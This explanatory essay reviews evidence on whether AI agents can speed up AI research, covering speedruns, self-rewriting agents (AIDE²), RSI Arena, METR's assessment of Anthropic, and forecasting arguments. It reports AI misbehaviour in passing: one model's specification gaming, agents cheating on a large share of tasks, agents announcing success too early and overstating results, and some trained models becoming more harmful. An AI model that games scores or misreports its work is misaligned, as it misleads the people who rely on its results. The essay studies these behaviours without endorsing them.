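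Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are some of the best evidence on this, and they support both sides. With only its written notes, Astra scored 62.7%, so it lost a good deal that it hadn't written down, which illustrates Patel's point about the saxophone. When it kept its earlier reasoning, the loss almost disappeared, without any change to the model itself. But a game takes only a few hundred or a few thousand actions, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work over a year, when compaction would have to compress far more. Patel had seen compaction fail in programming, when a model undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

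Even a model that learned continually might not learn as people do. A clever person with amnesia can still form a new concept from a few examples. If LLMs cannot, more memory would not make them equally clever, because they would still learn slowly from the added experience.

Ruthenis made this wider claim. He thought an LLM's skills were like isolated points, each with a small neighbourhood, so a model could be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that any person would find almost identical. He predicted that training on checkable answers would make LLMs reliable in certain settings, but that they would fail outside them. His example was game-playing, where the agents of early 2025 got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against him on games. His prediction about areas without easy checks is harder to judge, because people disagree about what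 success there would look like.

LeCun objects more fundamentally that predicting text is the wrong basis for a general intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions. Astra can turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, which suggests that LLMs can build some models of this kind, although simple grid games are much simpler than the physical world.

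### Could a replacement arrive soon?

Several of these critics don't think AGI must be decades away if LLMs never become general enough, though many people draw that conclusion. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach, "probably in 2030s, possibly tomorrow", and guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects AGI to come from a new kind of system that learns more as people do. He thinks it might seem to arrive with almost no warning, because until it worked it would appear only in a few obscure papers that hardly anyone took seriously, and trends in LLM benchmarks would not predict it. He compares this to 2018, when LLMs were the subject of little more than a paper or two and no AI could pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions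 of dollars on LLMs, which could pass almost any written exam.

Critics of the comparison reply that seven years of enormous investment hadn't turned LLMs into AGI. They also doubt that software and chips designed for LLMs would suit a different system. Byrnes answers that the next approach should develop faster because it could use much of what the industry has built since 2018, including data centres and tools for running large experiments.

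He also believes that the human brain uses much less computing power than today's LLMs. If he is right, a new system might need only a small part of one company's chips. A small group could then build it, and millions of copies could run soon afterwards. This resembles the single project Yudkowsky expected in 2008. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if running such a system takes little computing, finding the right design may take a great deal, since researchers would have to test many designs that fail.

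Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, reaches a similar conclusion about timing without predicting what the new approach will be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

t ÷ (a + t).

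Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before his essay, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |

Alexander points out that a 25% chance within three to five years overlaps with the dates that believers in LLMs give for AGI. He also doesn't expect a long delay between the idea and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and they now have that scale. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume where it had stopped.

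Lindy's Law is a weak basis for exact percentages because it uses only the time since the last advance, so the answer depends on which advances count. Alexander's own list also includes the training that produced chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and starting from either would make the next step look much closer. On the other hand, AGI may need two or three advances as big as the transformer, or the next one may improve AI greatly without making it general. The few months of confusion he predicts also seem optimistic, because an idea that works in a small experiment can take years to work at scale. Still, the argument needs only a substantial chance of a replacement within a few years, and the amount of money and talent in the field is a good reason to expect one.

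This chance affects how much the dispute over LLMs matters for timelines. The earlier example assumed a 60% chance of AGI by some date if LLMs are general and a 15% chance if they aren't, so someone 95% sure of their generality and someone 5% sure of it gave forecasts about 40 points apart. Alexander's rule gives a 36% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within five years. If the 60% covered the same five years and AGI immediately followed such an advance, which is a generous assumption, 36% would replace the 15% and the forecasts would be only about 22 points apart. An advance as big as deep learning has a 24% chance, so the gap would be about 32 points.

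## 2025 and 2026: experiments on AI agents doing AI research

A model that can master an unfamiliar game may still be no use for research. Step 2 of the argument is that systems that reason generally can do AI research, and from 2025 onwards many groups tested this directly by giving models research tasks. Most groups tested agents, meaning LLMs in a scaffold that lets them write and run code for hours or days without help. The tasks ranged from speeding up an existing program to answering questions that had no published answer.

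### People working with AI tools

The best-known early trial tested people using AI. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to be cautious about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 from their own impressions. The slowdown itself is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. When METR repeated the trial with later tools, developers seemed to be faster with AI, but the estimate was unreliable because many didn't submit tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

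METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the speed-up compared with using no AI. The estimate also counts only the hours in which a person was working, so a project that spends days waiting for training runs would gain less.

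### Speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup made through 82 successive improvements. METR (2026) used the contest to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

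METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and LLM-generated estimates of how much work each record took. Six models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate, a 1.5% speed-up by a person would cost about $3,750. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

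The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes deep improvements from shallow ones. Its example of a deep one is Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Shallow improvements adjust what is already there. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest for image recognition, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained most of their speed by slightly shortening the training schedule. Fable 5 went further and added new ideas to the best existing solution. According to the post's title, it also engaged in specification gaming, which means exploiting gaps in the rules to get a better score.

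Shallow improvements may still matter a great deal. Making training 33 times as fast would take about fifteen improvements the size of Muon, so most of the gain came from other changes. That fits Robin Hanson's view that competence accumulates through many small insights, and it would allow agents without deep ideas to contribute a lot, as long as there are small ones left to find. METR's agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, and they found little left to improve. Other tests leave agents more room. The company Prime Intellect runs a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Its agents start from a baseline of 3,290 steps, although someone had already claimed a record of 2,600, so an agent could beat the baseline by a fifth and only match that record.

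### Agents that rewrite an agent

A scaffold is a program too, so an agent that improves programs can work on scaffolds, including its own. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI built to do this. Each round has four steps.

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of a research agent, with their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
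2. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget for each.
3. The system scores its solutions on data the agent never saw and averages the scores into a grade.
4. If the grade is the best so far, the next round edits the new version.

Only the code around the LLMs changed. In an eight-day run, 7 of 99 proposed rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years' work by its staff, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

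The improvements were sensible engineering. The first version always built on its highest-scoring solution and reread its whole history before each attempt. The final version pursued several strategies at once and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated, by raising its measured score without achieving the task's real purpose, fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade did not directly reward cheating less.

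This doesn't yet show that the improved agent was better at making improvements, because Weco's production agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run proposed the rewrites in three new runs, and the production agent proposed them in another three. All six runs had the same starting point and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs with the improved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean that it was more efficient. But the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

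AIDE² therefore supports step 3, that research done by AI improves AI systems, but doesn't settle step 4. The paper's title claims more than the experiment found if "recursive self-improvement" is meant in the narrower sense.

### Agents that train a model

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models the larger job of turning a base model into an assistant that people would want to use. A base model only continues text, and this one had never learned to end its answers. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data and methods, and no person wrote any training code. NVIDIA had made the base model and had also turned it into an assistant, which served as the human comparison.

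All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people rated NVIDIA's assistant slightly higher, by a margin that implies it would win about 53% of votes. The two were level after an adjustment for length and formatting. NVIDIA's assistant had its reasoning turned off for these comparisons, so the agents were not competing with NVIDIA's best.

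The agents got these results with standard training methods. All of them trained the model on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained it further on preferences between answers. Using more of the budget didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

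In a second stage, each agent received people's votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, but the median gain on benchmarks was only 2% of the original gap, and gains in ratings were unrelated to gains on benchmarks. The model whose rating rose most had begun giving answers about eight times as long. Each agent worked on what it expected people to measure, and the instructions didn't mention safety. In the first stage, three of the models gave more harmful help than the base model had.

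RSI Arena also tests only step 3. Leading models did the training in both stages, and the small models they produced never trained anything. To complete the loop, Astra would have to train its own successor, and that successor would have to do the next round better. Other tests of self-improvement often don't have the improved model do the next round either. *RSI-Env* (2026) observes that the experiments reported for RSIGym don't let updated systems take over later rounds, and that RSI-Forge passes on code and notes while the model stays fixed. RSI-Env is designed so that the updated model and scaffold carry on the research.

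### Finding a method that people had found

Training an assistant takes skill with known methods, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether agents could invent a new one. The evaluators choose a recent paper that a model has never seen and ask the model to find an innovation that brings the same improvement (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The first version used a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Any method that worked as well would have counted.

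The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test had a clear score, as the speedruns did, and the agents had money for experiments, so neither a vague goal nor a lack of resources can explain the whole shortfall.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the human method succeeded well enough for people to write it up and for Epoch to choose it. Most research projects, including most by good researchers, would not match it. A fairer baseline would be the typical result of several researchers who spent the same money on the same problem. The comparison also uses only one human method, which is a small sample. But laboratories need occasional large successes, and an automated AI researcher would have to produce them.

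### Unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without using a score. It took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One asked how the personas of LLMs are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect when the tables of data given to a model differ from those it can handle well. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

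The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the scaffold, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers, however, gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

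The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked or made up themselves, got weak results and abandoned them. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents tried their most ambitious idea first, so each time they rejected an idea too quickly, they moved on to a less ambitious one. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

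The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to change the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better researchers, although a reviewer that rejected every draft may not be able to recognise a good one.

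This result has several limitations. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way of answering. The original authors had also worked for months, though more time might not have helped the agents, since both finished with over half of their budget for model calls unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in its own scaffold on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the results may well be better.

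Agents have done better in ordinary peer review. An agent called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers cheaply and report only the successes.

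A larger experiment gave results consistent with the two rejections. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that chose their own questions within broad themes and published 936 studies over 12 weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity. But 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The agents tended to study small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

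A smaller study from early 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four attempts to have agents take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Three of the attempts failed. Recurring problems included agents drifting from the planned method during implementation and announcing success too early.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Some agents have outperformed human researchers on projects that last for days. In an experiment by Wen and others, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a team of AI agents, worked in parallel on the safety problem of training a stronger model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among those in which agents beat expert human performance, but note that the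 human effort used for comparison was limited.

This research problem needed new ideas about training, and the agents could use the stronger model's performance to check after every experiment whether an idea had worked. The agents in the experiment based on the two NeurIPS papers had no such measure and had to decide for themselves what would make an experiment convincing. This is probably the main reason the results differed, although the two experiments also had different models, budgets and standards for success.

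### Is research judgement the bottleneck?

If agents can do the engineering, research judgement may limit how much they can speed up research. *TastyBench*, a forum post proposing a way to measure research judgement, points out that it multiplies the value of computing power, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from each chip. Better judgement would therefore ease the compute bottleneck, since researchers who learned twice as much from each experiment could produce up to twice as much with the same chips.

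*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement about experiments. The benchmark has eight problems typical of AI research at the leading laboratories. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so that programming skill does not affect the score. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2.

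The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but how much better is unclear. For leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. When Sherburn used final scores instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout.

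Both trends can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert scores 70 after 20 hours of computing and 72 after 40. A model that scores 72 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although it is only two points ahead. When scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt, small gains in quality look like large savings in compute. Those savings would be real for a laboratory short of chips. However, a trend based on less than a year of data and eight problems could easily change.

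Models do less well on tests of choosing what to study, which TasteVal doesn't measure because it gives every model its problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. Random guessing would match or beat Fable 5's score about one time in 25. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

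Both tests use human choices as the right answer. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, so the tests can show that a model falls short of ordinary human judgement but not that it exceeds it. The Kirgis experiment gives more direct evidence of weak judgement, because its agents' choices led to bad papers. Those agents also failed at designing experiments, which TasteVal finds newer models do well. The difference may be because Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 4.8, or because a model designs better experiments when each one returns a score.

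### What the successes have in common

Nearly all the successes came on tasks with a score that a computer could check. Epoch's test also had such a score, but the agents achieved only 15% of the gains. An agent can use a score to pick the best of its ideas, but it first has to think of a good one. That takes either a fair chance of success on each attempt or enough attempts to make up for a poor chance.

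The time and compute an experiment takes therefore matter nearly as much as the score. An agent in a speedrun can test a change in minutes, while a new training method may need hours on many chips. Testing whether an agent has become a better improver takes even more time and compute. The ignition test took six runs of 50 steps, with a full set of research tasks at each step, and the answer was still unclear. If AI companies face the same problem at a larger scale, noise will slow the loop down, because they won't be able to reliably identify and keep the better improver.

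Inaccurate reports make this worse. Two of METR's six models appeared to make progress, but checking showed that they hadn't. Owen and Bye warn in their article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" when asked whether it can automate AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents treated a few failed experiments as proof that an approach couldn't work, though the researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented data, and saw them give up attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. The 936 agents often overstated negative results in the same way. When a task has a score, someone can find the error by rerunning the program, but otherwise an expert has to read the paper closely, which takes up the human time that automation was supposed to save.

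In almost every success, people also chose the question. How much this limits the feedback loop depends on how much of AI development consists of improving known measures, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents' success varies widely even among a laboratory's everyday tasks, from 79% on those that involve monitoring training runs to 25% on those that involve writing code to serve models. If open-ended questions make up half of the work and people still have to answer all of them, agents can at most double the pace of research.

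## 2026: measurements of acceleration inside the laboratories

Inside an AI laboratory, people choose the questions and direct AI systems all day, using unreleased models and far more computing power than outside testers have. Experiments on agents working alone therefore don't settle how much AI speeds up research there. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published several measures of AI's part in their own work, and in November METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. Most of the companies' figures measure how much work AI does. The acceleration factor is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI.

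### From lines of code to progress

Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer was producing about eight times as many lines a day as before 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

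Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if each line is as useful as lines were before, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under all the standard economic models he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple model, the gain depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to coding. Suppose that share, *s*, hasn't changed, and that code and other work can partly replace each other. In one common version of this model, eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by 8ˢ. That is 2.3 times if coding was 40% of the job and 1.5 times if it was 20%, and it exceeds 2 only if coding was more than a third. If agents also use twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the 2.3 falls to 1.7.

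Employees' own estimates are higher. In one survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* then asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic for its own estimate of "serial labor acceleration", roughly how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get as much done. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's 2025 trial with software developers had also shown that people are bad at this kind of estimate.

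By October, staff responding to informal emoji polls on the company's Slack estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Even a true twelvefold gain would not make research 12 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. If labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, one of the cases in the growth models, 12 times the labour produces only 1.8 times the research. The polls could therefore be badly wrong, or they could be roughly right about individuals while the company's progress only roughly doubled.

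Hours of agent work are no better as a measure. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is a real gain, but people presumably tried their best ideas first. Someone who used to test the two most promising of ten ideas and now tests all ten runs five times as many experiments, but the extra eight are the ones they thought less likely to work.

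Anthropic also reports results on particular tasks, including a recurring test of speeding up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. These are large improvements in ability, but the 52-fold speedup applies only to the test program. A real training run gains much less if engineers have already spent years speeding up its code.

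### Research that Claude leads, and OpenAI's research intern

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise it. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on what those models classify as leading.

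This measure is closer than a share of code to the input the growth models use, because it covers research as a whole. But if the 26% refers to work that used to take up 26% of people's time, and Claude now does it instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), unless Claude also helped with the rest. The gain is smaller if Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

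OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

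On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. The two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, lists the tests used to judge whether a model reaches High separately from those included for information. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score.

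Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a pace of progress five times that of 2024, kept up for several months. Because only Critical includes a test of pace, OpenAI can rate a model High based on its usefulness to researchers, without measuring how much faster its research goes.

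Each company chose its own definitions for these measures, and the definitions differ. In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far better models can be traced to ideas from AI. Several laboratories had said that AI writes most of their new code, but none had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda. None of the published figures covers where the ideas behind better models came from, which matters most for a feedback loop.

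### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked with Anthropic's data to measure progress itself. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and the team did not try the unreleased models itself.

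METR had reasons to doubt that it would find much acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR's reasoning appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. After seeing the evidence, most of the team agreed that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised if it had really increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

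The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate such an index, researchers estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against the date when most employees could use each model. The slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

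Because METR used the dates when models became available internally, it could include models that the public had never seen, three of which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models.

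The newer models also help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 9 more. Progress that year looks 1.9 times as fast, but the next year brings only 10 points again. Mowshowitz observes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was such a jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

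### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the interval leaves out the choice of which models to include, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

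The assumption matters because points on the scale can represent different amounts of progress. A gain of 10 points in one year and 19 in the next means that the pace nearly doubled only if every point represents the same amount of progress. If each later point represents 60% as much progress as an earlier one, the 19 points are worth 11.4 of the earlier ones, and the pace has hardly changed. All of METR's estimates are above 1, which indicates acceleration, but the public data can't rule out an acceleration of 1.1, which would matter little.

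Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which METR lists among the reasons its figure may be too high. A company that falls behind and then catches up speeds up more, relative to its own past, than the field as a whole. Part of the 1.9 would then reflect a recovery that ends once Anthropic has caught up. For a forecast of AI in general, 1.4 may therefore be a better starting point than 1.9, although it excludes other companies' unreleased models.

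The index also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, the kind on which agents had done best in outside experiments. If Anthropic's models improved more slowly at open-ended work, the overall acceleration is smaller than the index suggests. METR says it could also be larger, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and gains on the index had sometimes understated gains in practical use.

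### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can also get better models faster by increasing its training compute more quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, raised this possibility earlier in the year. Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If its training had used more compute than the trend, progress would slow again once compute returned to the trend. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, because there were no reliable public estimates of the compute.

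METR had Anthropic's own figures and is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute kept growing and improving the models, but it did so in the earlier period as well, so it can't explain why the later period was faster. The finding doesn't rule out more staff, better data or more chips for experiments as causes. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

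METR nevertheless attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration by October to AI, a subjective estimate based on interviews, surveys and internal data, much of it unpublished. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The table shows the acceleration factor for different shares, assuming AI gave no help in the earlier period.

| Pace compared with before | Factor if AI caused half of the added speed | Factor if AI caused 80% |
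|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low case) | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times (other developers included) | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 2 times (central estimate) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 times (METR's high case) | 1.50 | 2.14 |

METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace all year, and other causes supplied 60% of the added speed at the start but only 20% by October, then their contribution shrank by two thirds while AI's grew to replace it. That could have happened if, for example, a burst of hiring had a temporary effect. Otherwise, the overall pace was still rising during the year, and an average of 1.9 understates Anthropic's pace by the end of the year.

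### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could say whether its conclusions relied on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

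Mowshowitz takes this to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The full report therefore might not remove the doubts about the public figures.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk giving other laboratories a roadmap. This is a serious reason if the methods are easy to copy, but it would also justify hiding the most important evidence in every future assessment.

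Both organisations had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress even if regulators did not. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. A separate agreement from October may make later work easier to trust. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, with redactions limited to material such as customer data and some details of model design.

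### Had Anthropic's research already doubled in speed?

According to Benzinga's (2026) summary, Anthropic said in its August public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. The company had become less confident of this because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A reader of the public version could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated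 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

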